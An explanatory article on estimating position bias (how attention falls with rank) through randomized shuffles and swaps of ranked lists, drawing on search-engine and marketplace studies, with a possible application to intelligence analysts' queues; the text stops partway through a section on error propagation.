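# Randomized reordering as a measure of attention by rank, and its possible use on intelligence analysts' queues

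## Why clicks alone do not show how far down a list people look

A machine-ordered queue is a list of reports, tips, images or alerts that a computer model has scored and sorted so that people can work through it from the top. Suppose an intelligence analyst starts a shift with 200 items in such a queue and opens 18 of them, but not item 30. The analyst may have read its title and decided that it did not matter, or may have stopped at item 25 and never seen it. The system records item 30 as not opened in both cases. The difference is important to whoever is responsible for the queue, because only in the first case has a person judged the item.

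Search engines have the same problem. A search log records each query, the results in the order displayed, and the reader's clicks. Readers give more attention to the top of the list, an effect that *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and de Rijke, 2019) calls position bias, so a result low on the page can get no clicks for reasons unrelated to its quality. Randomized reordering is one way to measure how strong this effect is. Researchers make small random changes to the order of a list on some of the occasions when people see it, then compare how often people open the same items at different ranks. Some readers get a worse list as a result, and the experiment would be pointless if an ordinary log already showed how strong the effect is.

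### The position-based model

Researchers split a click into two events. The reader has to look at the item, and the chance of that at rank k is the examination probability, written θ_k (theta). Then the reader, having looked, has to want it. The chance that a reader who has looked at an item will open it because it suits the need is the item's relevance, written γ (gamma). The position-based model multiplies the two:

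P(click) = θ_k × γ

*Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, 2018) uses this notation for searches of people's own email and files. A log gives only the left-hand side, as the click-through rate, which is the share of displays in which readers click the item at a given rank. The counterpart for an analyst's queue is the opening rate.

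If 60% of readers look at rank 2, and 40% of those who look open the item there, the click-through rate is 24%. The other 76% of displays get no click. In 40% of all displays the reader never looked at the item, and in 36% the reader looked but didn't open it. The log records only the combined 76%.

The model simplifies by assuming that examination depends only on rank, and that relevance depends only on the item and the reader's need. Real readers depart from this, for instance by trusting whatever the system put first (trust bias) or by stopping at the first satisfactory item (the cascade model). Wang and colleagues nevertheless adopted it because it had done as well as more elaborate models in earlier comparisons. It is still in everyday use. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) and *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction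 data* (2025) both build on it.

### One ranking, many explanations

Suppose a list of five items always appears in the same order and is shown so many times that chance plays no part in the click-through rates. Here are two explanations for the same rates.

| Rank | Click-through rate | Steep attention: θ_k | Steep attention: γ | Full attention: θ_k | Full attention: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
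| 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Under steep attention, all five items are equally good and four readers in five never see the last one, whereas under full attention every reader looks at every item and the items get steadily worse. In both accounts, θ times γ at each rank equals the observed click-through rate exactly, so more displays would not help anyone choose between them. Any other examination curve also fits, provided it never drops below the click-through rate, because γ can be set to the click-through rate divided by θ_k.

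The trouble would be milder if items landed on the list in no particular order, since good and bad ones would then spread evenly over the ranks. But the whole purpose of a ranking system is to put the better items higher. Rank and relevance move together, which is what statisticians call confounding, and the effect on the click curve is easy to write down. If γ_k now stands for the average relevance of the items that the system places at rank k, then

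click-through rate at k ÷ click-through rate at 1 = (θ_k ÷ θ_1) × (γ_k ÷ γ_1)

With a competent ranking system the last ratio is below one, so clicks fall off faster than attention does. A supervisor who used a queue's opening rates to measure attention would conclude that analysts stop looking earlier than they do, and this error would grow as the sorting improved. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, compared several estimates of examination in Google Drive's search box with the results of a randomized experiment, and the raw click-through rate was the furthest off.

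Moving an item to another rank distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the system shows the first item from the table at rank 5 on some randomly chosen displays. Under steep attention, its click-through rate there will be 0.2 × 0.40, or 8%. Under full attention, it will stay at 40%. The item's relevance is unchanged, so within the model any loss of clicks must come from a loss of examination. The displays have to be chosen at random, because if the system demoted the item only when the item suited the reader less, rank and relevance would again be confounded.

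Moving items between ranks is not always enough, though. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example with four items and two rankings. In the order A, B, C, D the click probabilities are 0.90, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.05. In the order B, A, D, C they are 0.80, 0.72, 0.20 and 0.10. If θ_1 is set to 1, item A's fall from 0.90 to 0.72 gives θ_2 = 0.8. Item C's fall from 0.40 to 0.10 shows that readers look at rank 3 four times as often as at rank 4. But no item appears in both the top two and the bottom two ranks, so the clicks don't show how attention at the bottom two compares with attention at the top two. A θ_3 of 0.8 with a relevance of 0.5 for item C fits the data perfectly, and so does a θ_3 of 0.4 with a relevance of 1. One more ranking with C or D in the top two would determine θ_3.

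Two ranks are linked when the same item has appeared at both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Identifiability Matters* that relevance can be recovered from clicks, up to a common scale, if and only if these links connect all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. Dividing click rates by relevance then gives the examination curve. In a list that never changes, no ranks are linked. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, found the same in simulation, using a variant of the model that adds relevance and examination on a logistic scale instead of multiplying them. From a million simulated sessions with a fixed order, a model with a separate relevance value for every item failed to recover the examination curve they had built in, but it succeeded with some random reordering. Data on what the items have in common can sometimes replace the reordering.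 Under the linking rule, shuffling only the top ten items in an analyst's queue, however thoroughly, gives no information about how often analysts look at rank 30.

### Relative examination

Even the best experiment cannot determine the absolute values of θ and γ, because halving every θ and doubling every γ leaves each product unchanged. The steep-attention curve in the table, with its relevance of 0.40, could equally be 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 with a relevance of 0.80. Reordering experiments therefore estimate relative examination, θ_k ÷ θ_1, which is how often readers look at rank k compared with rank 1. Search papers call this ratio the relative propensity, and *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) defines position bias as the same ratio.

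The ratio θ_k ÷ θ_1 is enough for most purposes because it sets an upper limit on θ_k: θ_1 is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and θ_k is therefore at most θ_k ÷ θ_1. If relative examination at rank 30 is 0.2, analysts look at no more than 20% of the items that land there, and at least 80% go unseen. If analysts sometimes skip the queue altogether, θ_1 is below 1 and more than 80% go unseen. Some researchers assume the top rank is always examined, which makes relative examination equal to absolute examination. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* does this when it takes the click-through rate at the top rank as a direct measure of relevance.

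### A standard curve for simulations

To test their methods on simulated clicks, researchers have to decide how attention falls with rank. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used the formula

θ_k = (1/k)^η

and Agarwal and colleagues later did the same. The exponent η (eta) sets the steepness. At zero, everyone looks at everything.

| η | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 |
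|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The differences are much larger further down the list. An analyst would look at item 30 about once in five or six displays if η were 0.5, once in 30 if it were 1, and once in 900 if it were 2.

The formula is an assumption about readers rather than a finding. When Joachims and colleagues ran a swap experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles, their smoothed estimates over 21 ranks never went below about 0.12, whereas η = 1 would give 0.05 at rank 21. A smooth curve also cannot represent a sudden drop in attention, which may occur at the bottom of the screen. In a real experiment it is safer to estimate attention at each rank, or at least at several well-spaced ranks, than to assume the shape of the curve.

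### What the curve is good for

Search engine developers want the curve so they can correct their training data. A system that learns from raw clicks will overrate whatever was already at the top. To correct for this, they can count each click at rank k as 1/θ_k clicks. If θ_5 is 0.2, a click at rank 5 counts five times, to make up for four readers who would have opened the item but never saw it. The weighted clicks per display then average θ_k × γ × 1/θ_k = γ. Using relative examination in place of θ_k gives an average of θ_1 × γ. Because θ_1 is the same for every item, it does not change which items or ranking systems score higher.

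Joachims and colleagues proved that the weighting removes the bias on average, provided every rank that holds a relevant item has some chance of being examined. In their simulations, a system trained on unweighted clicks barely improved as clicks accumulated, while one trained on weighted clicks approached the quality of a system trained on complete human judgements. With few clicks, however, the weighted version did worse than the unweighted one, because a few heavily weighted clicks can change the result substantially. Weighting still helped when the assumed curve was somewhat too flat, but it could do harm when the curve was too steep, because clicks far down the list then count too much. If the true η is 1 and an engineer assumes 2, for example, a click at rank 10 counts 100 times when it should count 10.

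An intelligence agency might want the curve itself, to know which items go unread. Adding up the examination probabilities over all ranks gives the average number of items an analyst looks at. For a queue of 200, with the top item always seen, the sum is about 27 if η is 0.5 and about 6 if η is 1. Managers could use this figure to judge how long a queue their staff can cover. They could also use the curve to work out how much scrutiny an item loses when the scoring model puts it at rank 40 instead of rank 4, which matters a good deal if the model is sometimes wrong.

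### Watching the eyes instead

Eye tracking measures examination without this inference. A camera follows the pupil and the reflection from the cornea, and software picks out fixations, the moments of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds when the gaze rests on one spot and people take in most of what they see. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell undergraduates answering ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first, so an estimate based on clicks would have greatly overstated the drop in attention between them. Attention did drop around rank 6 or 7, where students had to scroll.

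On newer search pages too, clicks don't show everything people look at. In *AllSERP*, Edmonds (2026) analysed gaze recordings from more than 2,700 shopping searches on Google. People looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes but clicked on them only twice in the entire collection. They looked at only 55% of the ordinary unpaid results.

A fixation shows that the eye rested on a title, not that the person took it in, and eye trackers miss some fixations. In the Cornell study, the tracker recorded a look at the first result before only 90.6% of the clicks on that result, though people usually see a result before they click on it. It recorded a look at the first result before only 45.5% of the clicks on the sixth. The second figure is based on very few clicks, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that everyone examines the top result.

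Scale is the larger obstacle to eye tracking. The Cornell researchers got usable recordings from 29 of 34 participants in the first phase of their study and from 16 of 22 in the second. Equipment has improved since, but the basic arrangement is the same. For *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025), the source of the recordings that Edmonds analysed, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva brought 47 people into a laboratory and recalibrated the tracker before every block of ten searches. Searches averaged 22 seconds, so they recalibrated about once for every four minutes of viewing. An agency could run a study like this on a few dozen volunteers with mock queues. Doing it with several hundred analysts over months of real work would require a camera at every desk and frequent interruptions to recalibrate, and would still produce no data for the people whose eyes the tracker cannot follow.

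## Shuffling the top of the list: RandTop-n

RandTop-n is the most direct way to measure attention without cameras. Some of the times it displays the list, the system puts the top n items in a fully random order.

### How the design works

1. Engineers pick a small share of searches at random and leave the rest alone.
2. For each chosen search, the ranking system builds its list as usual. The software then shuffles the top n items so that every order is equally likely. Items below rank n stay where they are.
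3. The software logs the order that the reader saw, along with the clicks.
4. The engineers add up the clicks at each rank from 1 to n, leaving out lists with fewer than n items. Otherwise rank n would have fewer displays than rank 1.
5. They divide each total by the total at rank 1. The results are the relative examination of each rank.

Under the position-based model, the click-through rate at rank k over all the shuffled displays is θ_k times the average relevance of the items that landed there. Every item in the top n was equally likely to land at any of the n ranks, so this average is the same at all of them. Calling it γ̄,

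click-through rate at k ÷ click-through rate at 1 = (θ_k × γ̄) ÷ (θ_1 × γ̄) = θ_k ÷ θ_1

Wang and colleagues derive the result this way, as do Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*.

Suppose readers always look at rank 1, but look at rank 2 only 65% of the time and rank 3 only 45% of the time. The items that the system usually puts at these ranks have relevances of 0.36, 0.14 and 0.10, which average 0.20. The table gives the expected clicks from 3,000 displays in the usual order and 3,000 shuffled ones.

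| Rank | Relevance, usual order | Clicks, usual order | Average relevance, shuffled | Clicks, shuffled | Shuffled clicks ÷ clicks at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1,080 | 0.20 | 600 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 273 | 0.20 | 390 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 135 | 0.20 | 270 | 0.45 |

Clicks on the shuffled lists reproduce the examination curve exactly. Dividing the clicks from the usual order in the same way would give 0.25 and 0.13, making attention appear to fall much faster down the list than it does. The engineers don't need to know the relevance values, or even which items were on the list.

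Real counts vary by chance. If C_1 and C_k are the clicks at ranks 1 and k, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by m to the ratio multiplied by m, where

m = exp(1.96 × √(1/C_1 + 1/C_k))

For rank 2 in the example, m is 1.14 and the interval is 0.57 to 0.74. For rank 3, the interval is 0.39 to 0.52. Four times as many displays would roughly halve the width of each interval. The formula assumes at most one click per display, which was true of the Google services that Wang and colleagues studied, because the list of results disappeared as soon as someone clicked. It also assumes that displays are independent. If a few people account for most of the displays, the true uncertainty is larger.

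### Origins in email search

The method comes from a problem specific to private collections such as email. Millions of people may visit the same web page, but nobody else receives your email, so a search engine can't pool many readers' clicks on one message. It also can't hire people to judge the results, because they could only judge their own mail. Bendersky, Wang and colleagues point out in *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search* that searches with clicks are also a biased sample. If a relevant email always gets a click at rank 1 but only half the time at rank 2, a system that learns only from searches with clicks misses half the searches where the relevant email was at rank 2.

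Much the same Google team had described this distortion two years before the 2018 study, in *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (Wang, Bendersky and colleagues, 2016). That paper estimated the distortion with a randomization experiment and reweighted the training data accordingly. The correction significantly improved results in live tests on one of the world's largest personal search engines. Researchers had already shuffled lists in small user studies to see whether rank affected choices, but the 2016 work used random order to measure the effect so that a working search engine could correct for it.

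### What it costs readers

In their 2018 study, Wang and colleagues measured the harm by mean reciprocal rank. A click at rank 1 scores 1, at rank 2 scores 1/2, at rank 3 scores 1/3, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average score. If three searches end in clicks at ranks 1, 2 and 4, it is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.58. A higher figure means people clicked on results nearer the top.

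With the top three results shuffled, email search had a mean reciprocal rank 13.94% lower than in ordinary traffic. With the top five shuffled, file search had one 31.04% lower. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Shuffling more results should lower mean reciprocal rank further, but the two services also differ in other ways, so the gap between the figures doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling two more ranks.

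These figures probably understate the harm. In the worked example, mean reciprocal rank falls by 17%, from 0.85 to 0.70. Total clicks also fall, from 1,488 to 1,260, but mean reciprocal rank does not count the 228 extra searches that end without a click. When a reader settles for a poorer item that happened to land at the top, that click still receives the full score.

But shuffling worsens the ranking only for readers who get a shuffled list. If Google shuffled 1% of email searches, mean reciprocal rank over all email searches would drop by about 0.14%. That drop is easy to accept when the worst outcome is that someone takes longer to find an old email.

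### Public logs of shuffled lists

The best-known public log comes from the travel site Expedia, which released it for a data-mining competition in 2013. It has almost 10 million rows, one for each hotel displayed, and about 30% of the searches showed hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, cleaned the data, leaving 166,036 searches from an eight-month period. The average search displayed 27 hotels, so the shuffle extended much further down the list than Google's. Ursu also checked that the order was really random, and found that the share of randomly ordered searches stayed constant through the day and that a hotel's past sales did not predict its rank in those searches.

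Clicks fell steeply with rank even though quality did not. Compared with hotels at rank 21 or below, the chance of a click was 6.2 percentage points higher at ranks 1 to 5, 2.7 points higher at ranks 6 to 10, and 0.8 points higher at ranks 16 to 20. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its rank made no difference to whether they booked it. In Expedia's normal order, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, as one would expect if better hotels were ranked higher.

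Expedia published only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Leaving out searches without clicks doesn't change the click totals, so the ranks can still be compared. But nobody can work out from this log what the shuffling cost Expedia, because it omits the searches that people abandoned without clicking.

Researchers still rely on it. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) uses 51,510 of the shuffled sessions to separate the effect of rank from the appeal of the hotels. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) divides the click-through rate at each rank in the shuffled searches by the rate at rank 1, as in step 5, to get a realistic curve for its simulations.

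A second public data set comes from Mr. DLib, a service that recommends research articles. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) analyses about 1.6 million lists of six recommendations, roughly half of them shuffled. The lists appeared in Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. The 10 million recommendations drew only 12,543 clicks. In Sowiport's shuffled lists, the click-through rate was 0.189% at rank 1 and averaged 0.123% over all six ranks. In JabRef's, the corresponding rates were 1.276% and 0.683%. Dividing the average by the rate at rank 1 gives the mean relative examination over the six ranks, about 0.65 for Sowiport and 0.54 for JabRef.

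The JabRef figures also show that shuffling can do little harm. In lists that kept their usual order, the click-through rate at rank 1 was 1.281%, almost the same as in the shuffled lists. The recommender's first choice was apparently no more attractive than a random pick from its top six, so readers lost little when it moved, though shuffling a better ranking would do more harm.

### A marketplace that decided against it

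Thumbtack, an American website where people look for plumbers, house cleaners and other local professionals, considered a full shuffle and rejected it. Demsyn-Jones (2022) explains in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* that visibly poor results would deprive customers and professionals of good matches and could damage the company's reputation. They might also change the behaviour the company wanted to measure.

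Thumbtack used a milder kind of randomization. In half of its traffic, it typically swapped one pair of professionals in each search. The swapped pairs were neighbours, from ranks 1 and 2 down to ranks 10 and 11, plus ranks 11 and 19. The share of visitors who contacted a professional was 0.47% lower than in the untouched half, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Relative examination fell sharply over the first few ranks and then levelled off, with little change between ranks 11 and 19. Rank 10, at the bottom of the first page, was examined slightly more than rank 9. The curve was much flatter than the one Thumbtack had been using, which came from ordinary logs. The company had therefore been giving too much credit for contacts at low ranks.

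The company used the new curve to correct each professional's record of past contacts, one of the strongest inputs to its ranking model. In a live test, the new model raised the share of visitors who made contact by 1.6%. A later model that also weighted its training data by the curve added another 0.7%, though with weaker statistical support (p = 0.08). Both models included other new features, so the gains can't all be attributed to the curve. Still, a modest temporary loss seems to have led to a larger lasting gain.

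### Do people read a bad list normally?

Demsyn-Jones's worry about behaviour applies to any shuffle that readers can notice. People learn how far to trust a ranking and read accordingly. If the top of the list is obviously wrong, they may stop trusting the order and look further down, perhaps giving the first ten items equal attention. RandTop-n would then produce too flat a curve, and a manager who relied on it would overestimate how far down the list people normally look.

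Some evidence supports this. Collins and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues in which people were more likely to examine lower results when the higher ones were less relevant. *Exploring User Behavior in Email Re-Finding Tasks* describes an experiment in which crowd workers searched their own email with deliberately degraded rankings. Their behaviour changed significantly, though only under some conditions.

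Clicks from Mr. DLib are harder to interpret. Some of its shuffled lists came out in nearly reverse order, and in those the bottom rank got more clicks than usual and the top rank fewer. The best item's click-through rate was, on average, 29% higher than the average for the rank where it landed. Collins and colleagues conclude that many people look at the whole list. But the position-based model predicts the same pattern with no change in attention, because a better item gets more clicks at any rank where people sometimes look.

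Wang and colleagues got nearly the same curves from RandTop-n as from swapping neighbouring results, which readers are much less likely to notice. This is the strongest evidence that the distortion is small, at least for short shuffles, but they shuffled only three and five results. A random page of 27 hotels is much more noticeable, and nobody ran a subtler experiment on Expedia's customers for comparison. The distortion should also be smaller when shuffles are rare, because someone who sees one shuffled list in a hundred has little reason to change their habits, although they may still react to that one list.

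### How deep to shuffle

RandTop-n assumes less than the other designs. It needs the position-based model, but not repeated appearances of the same item or a model of relevance. Every shuffled display adds data on all n ranks, and the engineers can compare each rank with rank 1 directly instead of multiplying a chain of estimates. However, it gives no estimates for ranks beyond n.

As n increases, readers quickly become less likely to look at the system's top-ranked item. After a shuffle, that item is equally likely to be at any of the n ranks, so the chance that a reader looks at it is the average of θ_1 to θ_n. If examination follows the (1/k)^η formula with η = 1, an item that everyone would have seen at rank 1 is seen on 61% of shuffled displays when n is 3, 29% when n is 10, and 13% when n is 30. The reader looks at as many items as before, but more of that attention goes to less relevant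 items.

An agency that wanted to know how often analysts look at rank 30 would therefore have to accept that analysts would miss the model's top-ranked report on most shuffled displays. It would also have to repeat the experiment from time to time because, as Ai and colleagues point out, an old curve may no longer hold after the interface changes or people start using it differently.

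## Swapping pairs of results

Swapping two results disturbs a list much less than shuffling all of them. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pre-2005 Use To Test Swapping Position 2 & 4 For Years* (2016), the Google engineer Paul Haahr said in a talk that the company swapped results 2 and 4 for a tiny share of searchers, perhaps 0.02%, from about 2001 to 2005.

### What one swap shows

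In the Cornell eye-tracking study, some participants saw Google's results in the usual order, and others saw them with the top two reversed. Expert judges later assessed which of those two results was more relevant. Radlinski and Joachims (2006) list the clicks in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. The table below combines the two groups.

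| | Clicks when shown at rank 1 | Clicks when shown at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant result | 36 of 64 (56%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |
| Less relevant result | 19 of 56 (34%) | 4 of 64 (6%) |

Differences in click-through rate within a column show the effect of relevance, since the rank is the same, while differences within a row show the effect of rank, since the results are similar. For the more relevant result, the click-through rate at rank 2 was 0.41 times the rate at rank 1. Under the position-based model, this ratio is how likely users are to examine rank 2 relative to rank 1.

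The model also predicts the same ratio in both rows, but the ratio for the less relevant result was 0.18. One cell had only four clicks, so chance could explain the gap. A more serious problem is that the eye tracker in the same study recorded almost equal looks at the top two results. A swap measures the whole effect of rank on clicks, and some of that effect may come from users trusting the ranking rather than not looking at the lower result.

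### FairPairs

Radlinski and Joachims wanted to learn relevance. Search engineers had tried treating a click as a vote for the clicked result over the results that the reader had skipped above it. Such votes always contradict the existing order, so a system could satisfy all of them by turning the list upside down. FairPairs avoids this by randomizing the order within pairs:

1. The software picks one of two pairings at random. Either it pairs result 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, or it leaves result 1 alone and pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on.
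2. It exchanges the results in each pair with probability one half, independently of the other pairs.
3. It displays the list and logs the clicks.
4. When a reader clicks the lower result in a pair, the software counts a vote for that result over the one above it.

No result moves by more than one rank, and the top result moves on only a quarter of displays. Each result in a pair is equally likely to be the lower one, so the disadvantage of the lower rank affects both equally. Radlinski and Joachims counted only clicks on the lower result. Eye-tracking research had found that people are more likely to look at the result just above the one they click than at the one just below it, so someone who clicks the lower result has probably seen both.

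They proved that the more relevant result will get more votes on average if two assumptions hold. First, readers must respond to how relevant the results are, not to which documents they are. Second, a result's relevance must affect its chance of a click more than the relevance of the result above it does. A reader who skips a paper because they already know it would violate the first assumption.

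To test the method, they ran it for about three months on a search engine for the arXiv collection, which then held about 350,000 academic papers. The engine received 44,399 queries from 13,304 internet addresses and recorded 48,976 clicks. They had no human judgements of relevance to check the method against, so whenever a query returned more than 50 results, the software swapped the 50th with a randomly chosen one of the top eight. The 50th result should usually be worse than any of those.

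The votes agreed, with people clicking the lower result in a pair less often when it was the planted one. The difference was statistically significant at each of the first five ranks tested. The second assumption also held. Contrary to what one might expect, a planted result at the top of a pair made people slightly less likely to click the result below it, perhaps because they gave up after seeing a poor result. But this effect was much smaller than the effect of a result's own relevance.

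The trial also showed that rank strongly affects clicks. People clicked the fifth result on only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the 50th result on more than 5% when it appeared first or second.

The same log also provides a measure of examination. On displays that pair rank k with rank k+1, each result appears at each rank half the time, so average relevance is the same at both ranks. Dividing the clicks at rank k+1 by the clicks at rank k gives θ_{k+1} ÷ θ_k. This uses clicks on both results in the pair, whereas the relevance votes use only clicks on the lower one. FairPairs collects data quickly because each display covers about half of all neighbouring pairs. However, it also changes the results around each pair, and the planted results showed that a poor neighbour can affect clicks.

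### Landmark swaps

Joachims and colleagues designed a swap specifically to measure examination. They choose one rank as a landmark, usually rank 1, and exchange the result there with the one at rank k. If the system's first choice has relevance γ, its click-through rate is θ_1 × γ when it stays at the top and θ_k × γ when it moves. Therefore

click-through rate of first choices moved to rank k ÷ click-through rate of first choices left at rank 1 = θ_k ÷ θ_1

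No query or document has to appear more than once. The software decides at random which first choices to move, so the moved and unmoved ones have the same average relevance.

Joachims and colleagues used this design in the experiment mentioned earlier, where the smallest estimate was about 0.12. They ran it for seven days on their live search engine. On each search, the software swapped the top result with the one at a random rank from 1 to 21, so drawing rank 1 left the list unchanged. For ranks beyond 21, the researchers reused the value from rank 21.

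Each estimate must have been based on little data. The engine's ordinary log contained about 340 clicks a day, so a week at that rate would bring about 2,400, or roughly 115 for each of the 21 versions of the list, and only clicks on the result the system ranked first counted. To reduce the noise, Joachims and colleagues averaged each estimate with the overall click-through rate at that rank, scaled so that rank 1 equalled 1.

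This smoothing lets relevance back in. If w is the weight on the swap estimate and the raw click rates come from lists in their usual order, then

smoothed estimate = (θ_k ÷ θ_1) × [w + (1 − w) × (γ_k ÷ γ_1)]

where γ_k is the average relevance of the results that the system puts at rank k. If relative examination is 0.20, results at rank k are half as relevant as those at rank 1, and w is one half, the smoothed estimate is 0.15. The error makes the curve too steep, which is the more harmful direction when engineers use the curve to weight clicks. Averaging the swap estimates of neighbouring ranks would also reduce noise, without bringing in relevance.

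Agarwal and colleagues ran a longer landmark experiment on arXiv's full-text search from 14 May to 1 August 2018. The engine received about 53,000 queries and 25,600 clicks, and about half of this traffic went to the swaps. Each of the 21 ranks still got only about 1,260 displays, and the swaps gave much wider confidence intervals than the swap-free method the researchers were testing.

People outside a search company can run landmark swaps too. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, wanted to measure how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results, a central question in the European Commission's antitrust case over Google Shopping. They wrote a browser extension that ran on the user's computer and rearranged Google and Bing results, with the arrangement chosen at random for each search. Over five months, more than 80 people made about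 57,000 searches with it.

Swapping Google's first and second results cut clicks on the original first result by 42%, and swapping the first and third cut them by more than 50%. Examination relative to rank 1 was therefore about 0.58 at rank 2 and below 0.5 at rank 3. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the original first result lost 66% of its clicks, so a curve measured on one page layout may not apply to another. An agency that bought its ranking model from a contractor could use a similar method by making the swaps in the software that displays the queue, without changing the model.

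In the version of landmark swaps that uses ranks 1 to 21, the system's top result is equally likely to land at any of those ranks, just as in a full shuffle of 21 results. If examination follows the (1/k)^η formula with η = 1, readers see that result on only 17% of displays. The other results mostly stay in place, so swaps degrade the list as a whole less than a full shuffle does, but in an analyst's queue the displaced report would be the one the model ranks as most important.

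### Adjacent swaps

To reduce this harm, Wang and colleagues exchanged only neighbouring results. In their design, called RandPair, the software works on one pair of ranks at a time, exchanges the two results on half of the displays, and keeps a separate log for each pair. Both ranks then have the same average relevance, (γ_k + γ_{k+1}) ÷ 2, which cancels:

clicks at k+1 ÷ clicks at k = θ_{k+1} ÷ θ_k

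Multiplying the ratios for successive pairs gives relative examination at any rank:

θ_k ÷ θ_1 = (θ_2 ÷ θ_1) × (θ_3 ÷ θ_2) × … × (θ_k ÷ θ_{k−1})

In the earlier example with three results, the relevances were 0.36, 0.14 and 0.10, and readers looked at rank 2 on 65% of displays and at rank 3 on 45%. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 gives both an average relevance of 0.25, with click-through rates of 25% and 16.25%, a ratio of 0.65. Swapping ranks 2 and 3 gives both an average relevance of 0.12, with click-through rates of 7.8% and 5.4%, a ratio of 0.69. The product of the two ratios is 0.45, the correct value for rank 3, even though ranks 1 and 3 were never swapped.

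Wang and colleagues measured how much each swap harmed search quality in Google's email and file search. The table gives the change in mean reciprocal rank compared with ordinary traffic.

| Ranks swapped | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −6.80% | −12.44% |
| 2 and 3 | −0.56% | +3.75% |
| 3 and 4 | +0.20% | +1.09% |
| 4 and 5 | +0.38% | +0.36% |

Only the losses from swapping ranks 1 and 2 were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation in the other rows to the small number of clicks at low ranks. If swapping the lower pairs causes no loss and each pair is assigned a quarter of the displays, the average loss across the experiment is 1.7% for email and 3.1% for files, far less than with RandTop-n.

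Mean reciprocal rank isn't very sensitive to changes further down the ranking, though. In the three-result example, swapping ranks 1 and 2 lowers it by 11%, while swapping ranks 2 and 3 lowers it by less than 0.1%. The second swap still loses 0.8% of all clicks, because some readers never reach the better result. In a queue where one missed report can matter a great deal, an agency should count missed reports directly.

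The RandPair and RandTop-n curves match closely, though Wang and colleagues judged this from a graph and did not quantify the difference. The match supports the position-based model as well as the method. RandPair compares ranks 4 and 5 using the weaker results that the system puts there, whereas RandTop-n uses a mixture of the top five results. If examination depended heavily on the quality of the results, the two curves would probably have differed.

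Wang and colleagues used the RandPair curve to weight clicks in training data. The resulting ranking model scored 2.14% higher than an uncorrected one in email search and 0.15% higher in file search. The scoring also used weights from this curve, so this was not an independent test of the curve.

### Swapping less than half the time

The simple ratio of clicks works only when the software swaps a pair on half of the displays. If it swaps ranks 1 and 2 in the three-result example on only 5% of displays, rank 1 nearly always holds the better result, and the ratio of clicks is 0.28 instead of 0.65.

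Thumbtack had this problem because it spread its swaps over 11 pairs and swapped each pair on at most 4.55% of its traffic. Demsyn-Jones solved it by calculating a separate contact rate for each kind of professional at each rank. For rank 1, one rate covers professionals the system originally ranked there, and another covers those who moved up from rank 2. The plain average of the two rates gives both kinds equal weight, however rarely the swap happens. Dividing the same average for rank 2 by the average for rank 1 gives the relative examination. In the three-result example, the averages are 25% for rank 1 and 16.25% for rank 2, and the ratio is 0.65 again.

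Before the experiment, Demsyn-Jones estimated how much traffic it would need, assuming that rank caused half of the observed difference in contacts between neighbouring ranks and the quality of the professionals caused the rest. By this estimate, Thumbtack could not measure the difference between neighbours on the second and third pages in a reasonable time, because contacts there were too rare and the differences too small. The company therefore made the long jump from rank 11 to rank 19. It stopped short of rank 20 because results at the bottom of a page get extra attention.

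Besides the small drop in contacts, the share of visitors matched with a professional fell by 0.46%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Recording the swaps took little extra work, and the engineers could calculate the curve with ordinary database queries.

### How errors build up along a chain

Every ratio in a chain has its own random error, and multiplying the ratios combines the errors. The calculation is simpler with logarithms, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. If p is the click-through rate at a rank during a swap and n is the number of displays, the variance of the log of one ratio is approximately

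(1 − p_a) ÷ (n × p_a) + (1 − p_b) ÷ (n × p_b)

where a and b are the two ranks. This treats clicks at the two ranks as independent. Different displays supply the data for each link, so the variances of the links add up.

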